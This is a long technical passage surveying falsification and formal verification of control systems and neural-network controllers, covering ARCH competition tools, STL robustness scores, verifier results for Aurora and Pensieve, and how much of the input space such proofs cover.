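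**Language models** can also propose inputs. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a model the formula, the signal names, the last ten runs and each run's critical time, which is the moment that determined its score (minute 18 in run 4 of the server example). For AT1, the model proposed full throttle and no braking on its first attempt, before it had seen any scores. When the researchers removed the formula and the names, a smaller model needed about 25 simulations on average to find a failing run. The approach assumes that the names are informative, as "throttle" and "speed" are. It rarely or never found a run that broke the requirements that the magnet settle and that the condenser's pressure stay in its band, both of which test neural controllers.

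**Reweighted sampling** targets failures that need several rare conditions at once. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to produce inputs and matching traces together. A second model gives each sample a score S, which should be higher for samples that look more like failures. The sampler then weights each sample by e^(β·S). Suppose one sample in 10,000 is a failure, β is 1, and failures score 3 higher than everything else. Reweighting then raises the share of failures about twentyfold, to one in 500. It doesn't help if S doesn't rank failures above other runs, and learning a good S still takes real simulations.

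Some searches also save time by reusing parts of earlier simulations. *Fast Falsification* builds its signals piece by piece and stores the simulator's state after each piece. Runs 2 and 4 of the server example have the same load for the first ten minutes, so a simulator that can save its state could start run 4 at minute 10.

### Searching a cheaper model first

If one simulation takes hours, the search can use a fast substitute model and save the real simulator for checking what it finds. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes several tools that work this way.

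ARIsTEO runs the original model on a few inputs and fits a simple equation that predicts the next outputs from recent inputs and outputs. It then uses an ordinary search to look for an input that makes this substitute fail. If the original model also fails on that input, ARIsTEO has found a counterexample. Otherwise it refits the substitute with the new run and searches again.

FReaK goes further and uses a substitute that it can solve exactly. The substitute is a Koopman linearisation, which describes the system by an enlarged set of quantities that change approximately linearly from one step to the next. An optimisation program then finds the lowest-scoring trajectory that the substitute can reach, with the STL formula encoded as constraints. FReaK runs the corresponding input on the real system and, if the system doesn't fail, retrains the substitute. This works well if a linear model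 with a modest number of extra quantities can follow the system closely enough.

FalCAuN learns a finite-state machine, a table that gives the next state and output for each state and input. It needs a small number of possible inputs, so for the gearbox it allowed only three throttle settings and two brake settings, with a new choice every 2 seconds. A model checker, a program that explores all the behaviour of a finite-state machine, then searches the learned machine for a violation. If it finds one, FalCAuN runs the real system on the input that caused it. The same learned machine can be used to check several requirements on that system. FalCAuN can't find a failure that needs a throttle setting outside the three allowed, such as 70 per cent, and it can't handle formulas with very short time windows, such as 0.05 seconds.

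A substitute can also predict the score directly. One version of FlexiFal, the tool presented in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), fits a decision tree to pairs of inputs and scores. The tree divides the inputs into regions, and the tool tests inputs from a region with a negative predicted score or, if there is none, from the region whose predicted score is closest to negative. This method needs no model of how the system moves, but a new requirement means scoring the runs again and building a new tree.

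### Giving the search more than one number

In the server example, any jump that needs at most 9 extra servers leaves the score at 40 or slightly above, because latency returns to its usual level by the fourth minute. A search guided only by the score therefore can't distinguish a jump of 600 requests per second from one of 1,400.

ATheNA searches for a failing run by minimising a weighted average of the robustness value and a function written by the engineer. For AT1, the robustness value has a weight of 0.4 and the engineer's function has a weight of 0.6. That function rewards a high throttle in the first 17 seconds and little braking. For the autoscaler, the function could reward the largest rise between neighbouring blocks.

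The drawback is that the function directs the search towards failures the engineer already has in mind. The participants who ran ATheNA in the competition wrote their functions by reverse-engineering each model, and for two of the gear requirements they gave the robustness value no weight. These successes are weaker evidence that the tool can find a fault nobody expects.

ForeSee deals with the masking that occurs when a formula combines signals in different units. It follows one comparison in the formula numerically and treats the parts next to it as simply true or false:

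| Formula | Value at each moment if the search follows A |
|---|---|
| `A and B` | A's value if B is true, −∞ if B is false |
| `A or B` | A's value if B is false, +∞ if B is true |

A negative score still means the run fails, and a positive score means it passes. In the earlier example, with margins of 40 ms in latency and 0.02 in processor use, the standard score is 0.02. If ForeSee follows latency, the score is 40 and falls as latency rises. ForeSee never takes the minimum of the two margins, so their units don't matter.

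The best comparison to use as a guide isn't known in advance, so ForeSee tries them in a tree search, where each branch leads to one comparison. It runs CMA-ES for a while with a branch's comparison as the guide, then rewards the branch by how far the score fell as a share of its highest value. If latency margins fell from 120 to 30 ms, the reward is 0.75, and if processor margins fell from 0.10 to 0.08, it is 0.2. The search can compare these rewards because they have no units. It gives more runs to branches with high rewards, with a bonus for those it has tried less often. If a requirement fails only when several difficult parts fail together, no single comparison is a good guide, and the runs used to choose one are largely wasted.

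*Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) also uses tree search, but on the input signals, such as the throttle and brake, instead of the formula.

Another approach computes the set of all signals that violate the formula before the search begins. In the server example, a run fails exactly when latency is above 200 ms for four minutes in a row. Those four minutes can start at any minute from 0 to 21, so the failing traces form 22 boxes, one for each starting minute. In *Falsification and Control of CPS using the Language Set*, Abou-Mrad, Khandait and colleagues measure how far each trace is from every box. One of their algorithms runs a separate Bayesian search for each box in parallel, and another runs a single search that uses the distances to all of them.

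This gives the search information that the usual minimum leaves out. In run 1, the score of 40 comes from the quiet first block, and the window that later fails scores 44. Lowering the 44 to 41 is progress toward a failure, but the overall score stays at 40. Abou-Mrad and colleagues report searches up to 100 times faster. Calculating the boxes takes a lot of computation, but they depend only on the formula, so a team can reuse them whenever it retrains its controller. The method works on evenly spaced readings, and their algorithms cover requirements on a single signal.

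### What a neural controller changes

When a controller chooses among whole-number actions, a small change in its inputs often leaves its decision the same, so the trace and the score barely change. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues saw this with gear requirements, where the score stayed at fixed levels such as 0.5 and their search failed on two of the four requirements. The decision can also jump at other inputs, as with the radio controller that went from 3 units to 29. A search that relies on nearby inputs having similar scores can easily miss such a narrow region, and adding a few random runs across the whole range is a precaution that takes little compute.

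A tester with access to the network's weights can calculate how each output changes with each input and use these gradients to push the controller towards a bad decision. However, the robustness score depends on the whole control loop, so the gradients also have to pass through the simulator, and many simulators don't provide them. If the controller picks the highest-scoring of several actions, the gradient of its choice is zero almost everywhere, so the tester has to use the action scores instead. A learned substitute for the system can supply the missing gradients. A second version of FlexiFal trains a neural network as its substitute so that it can use algorithms designed to fool neural networks. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) learns differential equations for the system and searches for a violating trace by solving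 an optimal-control problem.

A tester can also aim for variety in the network's behaviour. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test has activated. FalsifAI, published in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in 2022, uses coverage measures that take time into account, such as whether a neuron stays active over several decisions, and favours inputs that increase them. This can lead the search out of a flat region, because a run may activate new neurons without changing the score. But new activity does not necessarily indicate a failure, and a network can fail without any.

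Compositional falsification, which Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia introduced in 2017, analyzes the network separately from the rest of the system. One of their examples is a car that brakes automatically when a neural network detects an obstacle in a camera image. The tester simulates each scenario with a detector that is always right and again with one that is always wrong. If the car stops in time both times or crashes both times, the detector's output makes no difference. The tester can then concentrate on the other scenarios when searching for images that the network misclassifies. For an autoscaler, the two extremes could be a controller that always runs the maximum number of servers and one that always runs the minimum.

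### Test generators that react

A recorded counterexample may pass after the next update of the controller, even if the fault remains. Suppose a retrained autoscaler aims for one server per 150 requests per second instead of 160. In run 5, it has 11 servers before the jump, and the run passes with a score of 2.5 ms. But a jump from 1,500 to 4,000 requests per second still fails, with a score of −10.5 ms.

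A test generator trained by reinforcement learning can adapt to such changes because it chooses each input based on the system's response to the last one. For the autoscaler, it would read the current number of servers and set the next load. CRLFal, a new entry in the 2026 ARCH competition, trains a generator of this kind. According to that year's report by Khandait and colleagues, the generator receives a reward after every step, based on how much the system's current behaviour contributes to violating the formula, whereas a search guided only by the robustness value gets one number at the end of each run.

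Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning*, train generators to be reused on software that developers change too often to run a full search each time. In one driving test, the generator controls the car ahead while the software under test tries to keep a safe distance. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a generator that causes a violation will still cause one if the tested car starts from a nearby position or moves somewhat differently. If a retrained controller passes, however, the generator may just be out of date, so reusing it can't fully replace a new search.

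The generator also needs limits. If the car ahead may reverse down the motorway, no software can keep a safe distance, and the failure is worthless. Qin and colleagues write such limits as STL formulas and rank them by priority. The generator earns a reward for making the tested car fail only if it has kept to every limit. Otherwise it gets a penalty, which is larger for higher-priority limits, so it can't make up for breaking an important limit by keeping to minor ones.

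### Confirming a counterexample

A failing run should be checked before anyone changes the controller, preferably by a different program from the one that found it. The ARCH organisers run submitted results through a validator, which checks that the inputs stay within the allowed ranges, that the verdict is correct, and that the reported score agrees with the verdict.

To replay a run, the tester simulates the saved input again with the same controller version and simulator settings. In the competition, the tools and the validator sometimes produced different results because their configurations differed. If the controller or the simulator acts at random, the tester should replay the input several times and report how often the run fails.

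**Ranges and rounding.** One competition requirement applied only to throttle angles below 61.2 degrees. The validator rejected some inputs because the file format had rounded values slightly below 61.2 up to exactly 61.2. Saving inputs at full precision or keeping the search slightly inside the limits avoids this.

**Sampling.** The validator failed to confirm some of FalCAuN's results, partly because FalCAuN ignores what happens between its readings. A requirement that something eventually happen can look violated if it happened only between two readings. Scoring the trace again with more frequent readings, or with a different rule for filling the gaps between them, reveals such cases. Run 5 scores −7.9 ms if each reading holds until the next and about −34.5 ms if straight lines connect the readings, so it fails either way.

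The validator also rejected several failures that ARIsTEO and ATheNA had found for the magnet controller. The participants inspected these failures by hand and concluded they were real, but the organisers didn't have time to find the fault in the validator.

Simplifying the input can then show what caused the failure. Replacing the loads in run 5 with 1,600, 1,600, 1,600, 3,950 and 3,950 gives the same score, so only the jump matters. An engineer can check traffic records for whether load has ever more than doubled within a minute. They can also try the jump on a test copy of the real service, where latency depends on more than the number of requests per server.

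## What falsification finds in learned controllers

Each year, the ARCH competition tests how often falsification tools can find failures in two neural controllers, a network that positions a levitating magnet (NN) and a recurrent network that controls a steam condenser (SC). Each tool gets ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The teams run their tools on their own computers and submit the failing inputs for validation. For 2026, Khandait and colleagues report how many of the ten trials found a failure and the average number of simulations in the successful trials.

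Each requirement is tested in two settings. In the free setting, each team chooses the shape of the input signal within given limits. In the fixed setting, all teams use the same input format, which for the magnet is three constant target positions in a row.

The magnet has two further requirements. The first loosens the tolerance from 3 to 4 per cent of the target position (β = 0.04), so at position 1 the magnet may be off by 0.045 instead of 0.035. The second, NNx, keeps the target close to 2 and sets three conditions on the first three seconds. One condition requires the magnet to pass 3.2 within the first second, so a controller that moved it smoothly to its target would violate NNx. NNx is therefore a better test of the search tools than of the controller.

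### Results for the magnet and the condenser

The table gives the number of trials out of ten that found a failure, first in the free setting and then in the fixed setting. A dash means there is no result. The FReaK row comes from the 2025 report because FReaK did not enter in 2026. The ConBO-LS row also repeats results from 2025 because its team submitted no new ones.

| Search | NN | NN, β = 0.04 | NNx | SC |
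|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10 / 10 | – / – | – / 8 | – / – |
| ARIsTEO | 3 / 10 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| ATheNA | 10 / 10 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| ForeSee | 10 / 10 | 9 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| ConBO-LS (Bayesian search) | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| GLLMPro (GPT-5 proposes inputs) | – / 10 | – / 10 | – / – | – / – |
| FReaK (2025) | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / – |

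The original magnet requirement is easy to violate. In the free setting, random sampling needed about 39 simulations on average to find a violation, so roughly 2.6 per cent of its signals made the controller fail. FReaK needed two simulations, ForeSee 73, ATheNA 198 and ConBO-LS 367, although part of the difference may come from the signal shapes each team chose. In the fixed setting, which uses a different input format, random sampling needed 277 simulations for the same controller. That implies a failure rate of about 0.36 per cent, roughly one seventh of the rate in the free setting.

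Three of the tools could no longer break the requirement in the free setting when its tolerance was loosened by one percentage point. GLLMPro, which entered only in the fixed setting, broke the looser requirement in every trial, after 170 simulations on average. This is a better result for language models than that of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, whose search rarely or never broke the magnet requirement.

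A difference of two or three trials between tools means little, because the same tool's count can change by that much from one year to the next. On the looser requirement in the fixed setting, ForeSee went from 8 successes in 2025 to 5 in 2026, and ARIsTEO went from 2 to 4.

The condenser controller is required to keep the pressure within a band. In 2025, Khandait and colleagues reported that FReaK broke this requirement in all ten free-setting trials, after 45 simulations on average. ARIsTEO, ATheNA, FalCAuN, ForeSee and ConBO-LS found no violation in 50 trials, which allowed up to 75,000 simulations. In 2026, ARIsTEO, ATheNA, FalCAuN and ForeSee failed again, and without FReaK, no tool broke the requirement. Someone who read only the 2026 report could wrongly conclude that the controller meets it. FReaK probably did better because it computes the worst signal for a linear model of the system,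 whereas most of the others look for a downward slope in the score.

### What "no failure found" supports

If a controller passes 1,500 independent random tests, its failure rate is below 0.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, by the 3/n rule. A controller with a failure rate of 0.2 per cent would pass all 1,500 tests only about 5 per cent of the time.

A failure rate of 0.2 per cent may still be too high. A run in the server example lasts 25 minutes, so a day contains about 58 of them, and that rate would mean a failure roughly every nine days. The bound also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled from. If the real service has customers who all arrive when a television programme ends, its load will make large jumps more often than it would with a sampler that draws each block of load independently.

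The gearbox requirement AT1 is that the car must stay below 120 for 20 seconds. In the fixed setting, random sampling found no failure in ten trials totalling 15,000 runs, which puts the failure rate under random inputs below about 0.02 per cent. The reinforcement-learning tool CRLFal found a failure in every trial, after 31 simulations on average. The requirement fails when the throttle is held fully open for 20 seconds, which is very rare among random signals but much less rare among drivers.

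A search guided by the score gives no bound of this kind, since each input depends on the results of earlier ones. For NNx in the fixed setting, random sampling found failures in eight of ten trials, with 8 failures in about 6,700 simulations, or 0.12 per cent. ForeSee found none in ten trials. Treating its 15,000 simulations as random samples would misleadingly put the failure rate below 0.02 per cent, about a sixth of the estimate from random sampling.

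### Part-X and its guarantee

Part-X tries to get a statistical guarantee out of a guided search. In the competition it worked roughly as follows:

1. It simulates 20 inputs and fits a Gaussian process to their scores, as Bayesian optimisation does.
2. If the model is confident that a region of inputs passes or fails, Part-X classifies the region. Otherwise it divides the region and simulates 20 more inputs in each part that is still undecided.
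3. It stops after at most 2,000 simulations.
4. It draws many values from the fitted models to estimate the share of the input range that fails, with lower and upper bounds at 95 per cent confidence.

For NNx in the fixed setting, the bounds were 0 and 1.2 per cent, consistent with the 0.12 per cent from random sampling. For the condenser in the free setting, both bounds were 0, although FReaK had found failures there. Both results can be right if the failing inputs are a tiny share of the range, or if FReaK used signals that Part-X's format cannot express.

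The results for AT52, another gearbox requirement, are harder to explain. AT52 requires the car to stay in second gear for a while after changing into it. In the fixed setting, Part-X gave an upper bound of 0 on the share of inputs that fail, although it found a failure in all ten trials. Random sampling needed only 74 simulations on average to find a failure, which suggests that more than 1 per cent of inputs fail. Khandait and colleagues publish the bounds without analysing them in depth.

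Part-X's weak point is probably its Gaussian process. The method assumes that the score is locally continuous, and its bounds are only as accurate as the Gaussian process's predictions for untested inputs. The score can change abruptly when a car changes gear or a network jumps from one action to another. Plain random sampling gives a cruder bound, but it needs no assumption about how the score varies with the input.

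### Learned against conventional controllers

Song, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, compared controllers on nine simulated systems, including cars, a chemical reactor and a wind turbine. Each system came with a conventional controller, and the researchers trained replacements with several reinforcement-learning algorithms. For every system, at least one controller met the hard safety requirement on 100 random inputs, so the researchers then used falsification. They ran four search algorithms for 30 trials each, with up to 300 simulations per trial.

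The table shows six of the systems. Each number is the highest count of successful trials, out of 30, that any of the four searches achieved.

| System | Conventional | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Steam condenser | 30 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Chemical reactor | 30 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Lane keeping | 30 | 0, 30, 30, 30 |
| Fuel control | 11 | 0, 30, 30 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 16 | 1, 9, 25 |
| Automatic parking | 0 | 30, 30 |

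Neither kind of controller is better in every case. The training algorithm mattered a great deal, since no search found a violation in one of the learned lane-keeping controllers, while the other three failed easily. Both learned parking controllers violated their requirement in the first simulation.

The comparison was also somewhat uneven. The conventional controllers came with the systems, whereas the researchers tried many training setups and reward functions for the learned controllers and kept the best. The conventional condenser controller failed on the first simulation because the condenser pressure briefly overshot, which tuning might have fixed.

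Song and colleagues conclude that existing falsification methods are not effective enough for learned controllers. Finding no violations doesn't show this by itself, because the controller may meet its requirement. The fuel-control results are better evidence, since one search made a learned controller violate its requirement in all 30 trials while two others never did. When they combined the two kinds of controller, switching between them according to the situation worked better in most cases than averaging their outputs or choosing one at random.

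### How far the system can drift

A controller can pass every test in a simulator and still fail on the real system, for example because the real car is heavier than the simulated one. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that looks for the smallest change in a system's parameters that makes a learned controller break an STL requirement. One search proposes changed parameters, such as a stronger response to steering. For each proposal, an ordinary falsification search looks for the run with the lowest robustness value. Testing 100 proposals with 100 simulations each takes 10,000 simulations.

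A single search can't easily find a failure and keep the change small at the same time. If it minimises the sum of the robustness value and the size of the change, it tends to miss small changes that only just break the requirement, because a larger change with a worse failure can have a lower sum. In the tests, such a search found no failure for a simulated lunar lander. The two-layer search found one at a distance of 0.02 from the normal parameters, after the parameters were put on a common scale. The smallest failing distance for the other five systems was between 0.07 and 0.30. These distances can't be used to rank the controllers, because they depend on how the researchers scaled each system's parameters.

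The direction of the drift also matters. In one example, a simulated car must drive between two boundaries below a speed limit. When its steering and speed response were both about 18 per cent weaker than normal (a distance of 0.19), the worst run the search found still passed. With another combination of changes, the car failed at a distance of 0.16. A single figure for how much drift a controller can tolerate would not show this.

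An earlier paper by the same group, *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), includes conventional controllers too. One of its methods draws 100 changes at random and repeats this three times, which gives an estimate of how much of the parameter range leads to a failure. Adding up the three repeats gives these shares:

| System | Conventional | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 9% | 22% |
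| Lunar lander | 24% | 33% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.3% | 18% |
| Water tank | 36% | 30% |
| Fuel control | 0% | 0% |

The conventional controllers coped better in three of the five systems, and by a wide margin in cruise control. The true shares could be higher, since the inner search may miss failing runs. Zhang and colleagues also found that as the system drifted, the robustness value often declined gradually for conventional controllers but dropped suddenly for learned ones. The learned cruise controller's value dropped when the lead car's maximum acceleration reached about 0.17. If that pattern is general, a learned controller that now passes comfortably may start to fail with little warning. But they describe this comparison as a side observation, and it covers only a handful of controllers.

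### Workloads that break autoscalers

In *Intelligent automatic load test generation for elastic microservice applications*, Zamponi, Masti and colleagues also test the kind of system used in the server example, looking for workloads that make an application slow despite its autoscaler. The autoscalers in their experiments use conventional designs, such as threshold rules and proportional control similar to that in Kubernetes, rather than learned controllers.

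During the search, their method uses a model instead of running the application. It models the services as queues that settle into a steady state between scaling decisions, and describes both the queues and the autoscaler with piecewise-linear formulas. An optimisation program can then search all permitted workloads at once. It returns a workload that breaks the requirement, proves that the model has none, or runs out of time.

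One experiment used a nine-service copy of AcmeAir, a common benchmark application. The average response time had to stay below 1 second, and the program added up the size of all violations over 30 minutes. To allow for errors in the model, it counted a workload as failing only if this sum reached 20. The number of users could not exceed 60 or change by more than 10 a minute. The program found a workload that keeps rising and falling, and the sum exceeded 20 in all 30 replays on the running application.

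A model of a real service is never exact, so the researchers randomly changed the model's service speeds by up to 20 per cent, 30 times, and generated a new workload each time. All 30 workloads broke the requirement on the unchanged application, with a median sum of about 251. They then generated 50 small applications at random. The program found a failing workload for 23 of them, and all 23 failed when the researchers ran them.

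For the other 27, the program proved that no sawtooth-shaped workload causes a failure in the model, which is a much stronger result than a search ending without finding one. The proof doesn't cover other workload shapes, and the model tends to underestimate response times when a service is close to its capacity, so the real applications could still fail.

The same method could in principle test a learned autoscaler, because a network with ReLU activations (which output the larger of their input and zero) also consists of linear pieces. But it would take much more computation. The queues in the AcmeAir experiment needed 300 yes-or-no variables, and a network with 128 ReLU neurons that made a decision every minute for 30 minutes could add as many as 3,840 more.

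## Proving monotonicity and input robustness over ranges of inputs

Most of the learned controllers in this section use ReLU neurons. Once we know which neurons are on (output more than zero), the whole network reduces to one linear formula, which programs can check exactly. A network verifier can therefore prove a property for infinitely many inputs at once. But 48 neurons can be on or off in about 280 trillion combinations, so a verifier has to rule out most of them without trying each one.

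### Checking Aurora under extreme conditions

Early checks on learned network controllers used conditions in which the right decision is obvious. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) introduced the tool whiRL and tested it on the congestion controller Aurora, among others. For each of its last ten decisions, their version of Aurora takes as input whether latency is rising, how latency compares with the lowest value so far, and the ratio of packets sent to packets that arrived. Conditions are excellent if latency is steady and within 1 per cent of its minimum and every packet arrives. They are poor if latency is equally low but the computer sends at least twice as many packets as arrive, which can happen on a link that drops excess packets instead of queueing them.

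The rule "if conditions stay poor, Aurora eventually cuts its sending rate" covers a series of decisions, so whiRL joins k copies of the network, one for each decision. Each copy takes the previous copy's inputs, shifted by one step, with a new measurement at the end. That measurement can be anything that counts as poor, so whiRL needs no model of the internet. The verifier looks for a run of up to k steps that returns to an earlier state without a cut, because Aurora could repeat such a loop forever.

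The verifier found no loop of up to 8 steps, but this was not a proof, because a longer loop could still exist. The queries took seconds for 3 copies and hours for 7 or 8, and at 9 copies the verifier timed out after 24 hours. Aurora did break a stricter rule that it must cut its rate immediately. In one case it held its rate steady despite heavy packet loss.

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) proved the "eventually" rule by k-induction. The verifier checks whether k decisions in a row, starting from any state, can all fail to cut the rate. If that is impossible, every stretch of k decisions under poor conditions contains at least one cut, however long the run lasts. With k = 5, the proof took about 4.5 hours. If the verifier finds k decisions in a row that fail to cut the rate, the result is inconclusive because the next decision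 might cut it, so the program tries again with a larger k.

The two papers report conflicting results for excellent conditions, under which Aurora should eventually raise its rate. Eliyahu and colleagues found a two-step loop in which it kept lowering the rate until it reached the minimum. Amir and colleagues report a proof with k = 2 that the rule holds. A loop of two bad decisions contains two in a row, so both results can't be true of the same network and input ranges. Amir and colleagues give the latency limit only as a symbol, so they may have used a narrower range. They may also have used a network from a different training run.

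### What fixed inputs miss

Amir and colleagues fixed more of the inputs when they checked the video controller Pensieve. Pensieve reads both the download time and the throughput of recent video segments, and throughput is size divided by time. Most verifiers accept only linear relations, so the researchers fixed the download time in each query. They tried 111 values, from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, and gave every recent segment in a query the same value. Their proof that Pensieve avoids the highest quality therefore applies to a steadily slow connection, but not to one where segments take 6, then 14, then 5 seconds.

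Checking a grid of fixed points would leave the inputs between them untested. Even with only three values for each of 19 inputs, the grid would have more than a billion points.

Eliyahu and colleagues found that the job scheduler DeepRM may try to start a job instead of waiting when a computer cluster has no free processors or memory. A single counterexample doesn't show whether this error is rare, but verifying a range of inputs can. Amir and colleagues let processor and memory use take any value and filled the queue with five identical jobs. Within seconds, the verifier proved that DeepRM always ranks starting the job in position 2 above waiting. With such a queue, DeepRM therefore never chooses to wait, even when no job can run.

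A verifier can also find the edge of a safe range by binary search, much as requirement mining finds a threshold. Amir and colleagues used this search on several Aurora controllers, all trained on the same data to a similar reward, to find the level of packet loss above which each always cuts its rate. For some controllers, every failure to cut the rate occurred when the highest recent loss ratio was at least twice the lowest, while for others only the size of the ratios mattered. The same search on the autoscaler could find the lowest load above which it always runs at least 12 servers.

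### Two copies, one query for each forbidden pair

To prove monotonicity or input robustness over a range, Zangooei and colleagues built a tool called diffRL. It works as follows:

1. It makes two copies of the network. The inputs to copy A can take any values in their ranges.
2. It sets the inputs to copy B equal to those of copy A plus the allowed change. For "higher load never means fewer servers", only load may change, and only upwards.
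3. It lists every pair of actions that would break the rule, such as 12 servers from copy A and 9 from copy B.
4. For each pair, it asks a verifier whether any inputs in the ranges lead to exactly those two actions.
5. If a verifier finds such inputs, they are a counterexample. If it proves that every pair is impossible, the rule holds over the whole range.

A query can also time out, which happened after 10 minutes in these tests. If a query times out and no other query finds a counterexample, the rule remains undecided.

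The network gives each action a score, and the controller takes the action with the highest one. A verifier can easily handle the condition that 1440p has the highest score, because with six bitrates this means five linear comparisons. Choosing whichever action scores highest is not a linear operation, and most verifiers can't handle it directly, so diffRL splits the rule into pairs.

Checking each forbidden action pair in a separate query finds the same violations as checking the full rule at once. For any inputs, copies A and B each choose one action, and the rule is broken exactly when that pair of actions is on the forbidden list.

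For Pensieve, the smallest forbidden drop is three levels. This forbids drops from 1440p to 480p, 360p or 240p, from 1080p to 360p or 240p, and from 720p to 240p, which makes six pairs. In general, n actions with a smallest forbidden drop of m give (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2 pairs. Input robustness forbids changes in both directions, which doubles the number.

| Controller | Actions | Smallest forbidden drop | Queries for monotonicity | Queries for input robustness |
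|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 6 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Radio controller | 15 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| Radio controller | 30 | 16 | 105 | 210 |
| Autoscaler, up to 20 servers | 20 | 2 | 171 | 342 |

An autoscaler with a separate score for each of 500 server counts would need 124,251 monotonicity queries. A network that outputs the server count as a single number avoids this, because one query can directly compare its outputs for two inputs. diffRL checks Aurora this way.

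Ties cause false alarms when the tolerance is 0, meaning that even a drop of one server is forbidden. The queries count a tie as a win for either action. If 11 and 12 servers have equal scores at some load, that load satisfies the query for the pair (12, 11) with no change in the inputs. Any controller that switches between 11 and 12 servers has such a load, so it would fail however well it behaved. Requiring the winning score in one copy to lead by a small margin removes the false alarm, but the query then misses violations smaller than that margin.

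### How the solvers reach an answer

Zangooei and colleagues sent their queries to three programs, each of which represents a common type of verifier. A tiny network is enough to show how they differ. Suppose x is the load on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network has two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x − 0.2)
h₂ = max(0, x − 0.6)
servers = 4 + 12·h₁ − 10·h₂

The requirement is at least 7 servers whenever x is between 0.6 and 1. The true minimum is 8.8, at x = 0.6, so the requirement holds.

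**Mixed-integer programming** gives each neuron a yes-or-no variable for whether it is on. A general optimisation program, here Gurobi, searches for the combination with the fewest servers. Two neurons have four combinations, but a quick calculation beforehand often rules some out. In this range both neurons are always on, so the formula simplifies to 7.6 + 2x and the minimum is at the smallest x.

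**Satisfiability modulo theories** (SMT) combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. The solver, here Marabou, assumes that a neuron is on, works out what follows, and drops the case as soon as it reaches a contradiction. For example, over the full load range from 0 to 1, it can drop the case where h₂ is on and h₁ is off, because no load is both above 0.6 and below 0.2. Marabou can also split a query into parts and work on them in parallel.

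**Bound propagation with splitting** computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. If the bounds are too loose to prove or disprove the property, the method splits the input range and tries again on each part.

| Load | Lowest h₁ | Highest h₂ | Lower bound on servers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.8 | Undecided, split |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 7.2 | Proved |
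| 0.6–0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 6.8 | Undecided, split |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 7.8 | Proved |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 8.0 | Proved |

The bound for the whole range is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, at a load of 0.6, with the highest h₂, at a load of 1, and no single load produces both. Alpha-Beta-CROWN, the program of this type in the study, gets tighter bounds by using sloping lines instead of fixed limits. Zangooei and colleagues found that splitting the input ranges worked better on their queries than splitting on whether neurons are on. They also tightened the bounds with the query's conditions, such as 1440p having the highest score in copy A.

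Splitting takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs, since halving each of 19 ranges once produces 524,288 parts. An input-robustness query is even harder because every input of copy B can differ from the corresponding input of copy A.

### Results for Pensieve

Zangooei and colleagues tested Pensieve networks of two sizes, with 103,174 and 27,142 parameters. Their rewards were nearly the same throughout training, but the verifier left about 45 per cent fewer queries undecided for the smaller network when checking the rule that higher throughput should not lower the bitrate. An engineer who wants proofs should therefore try a smaller network first, since it may earn just as much reward.

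Marabou didn't support Pensieve's architecture, which left two solvers, and neither was enough alone. About 60 per cent of the resolved queries for the larger network, and about 35 per cent for the smaller one, were resolved by only one solver while the other timed out.

They also checked copies of the network saved every 10,000 training steps. For the larger network, violations of the throughput rule were most common early on, and the share of proved queries grew as training continued. A few violations remained at the end, and some queries that had been proved safe became unsafe after more training, so a proof applies only to the version of the network that was checked. Eliyahu and colleagues had seen much less change in Aurora. The rules it met after seven training episodes already held after the first, and the others never held.

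### How much of the input space a proof covers

Many of these results apply only to part of each input's range. Zangooei and colleagues call this coverage, and a coverage of 60 per cent means the middle 60 per cent of every input's range. That sounds like more than half of all situations, but the shares multiply:

| Controller | Inputs that vary | Share of each range | Share of all combinations |
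|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 9 | 70% | 4% |
| Pensieve | 19 | 80% | 1.4% |
| Pensieve | 19 | 60% | 0.006% |

Pensieve has six more inputs, which describe the available bitrates, and the tests assume that every bitrate is available. A proof over nine inputs would need to cover about 93 per cent of each input's range to cover half of the combinations.

These percentages measure how much of the input ranges a proof covers, not how often the proof applies. If real inputs usually lie near the middle of their ranges, a proof with 70 per cent coverage could apply most of the time, but for Aurora the opposite seems likely. On an uncongested link, latency is at its minimum and every packet arrives, so both measurements are at the ends of their ranges. If the share of packets that arrive can run from 0 to 1, the middle 70 per cent includes only states in which between 15 and 85 per cent arrive, which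 leaves out a network that is working normally.

For Aurora, all three solvers proved two monotonicity rules and input robustness at 70 per cent coverage. At 100 per cent, only the mixed-integer solver finished within the time limit, and it found violations of all three rules. Each violation must have at least one input outside the middle 70 per cent of its range.

In each violation, the chance that Aurora raises its rate for one input and lowers it for the other is at least the 48 per cent calculated earlier. If its average action were 0.25 for both inputs, randomness alone would make it raise its rate for the first and lower it for the second 21 per cent of the time.

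### Results for the radio controller

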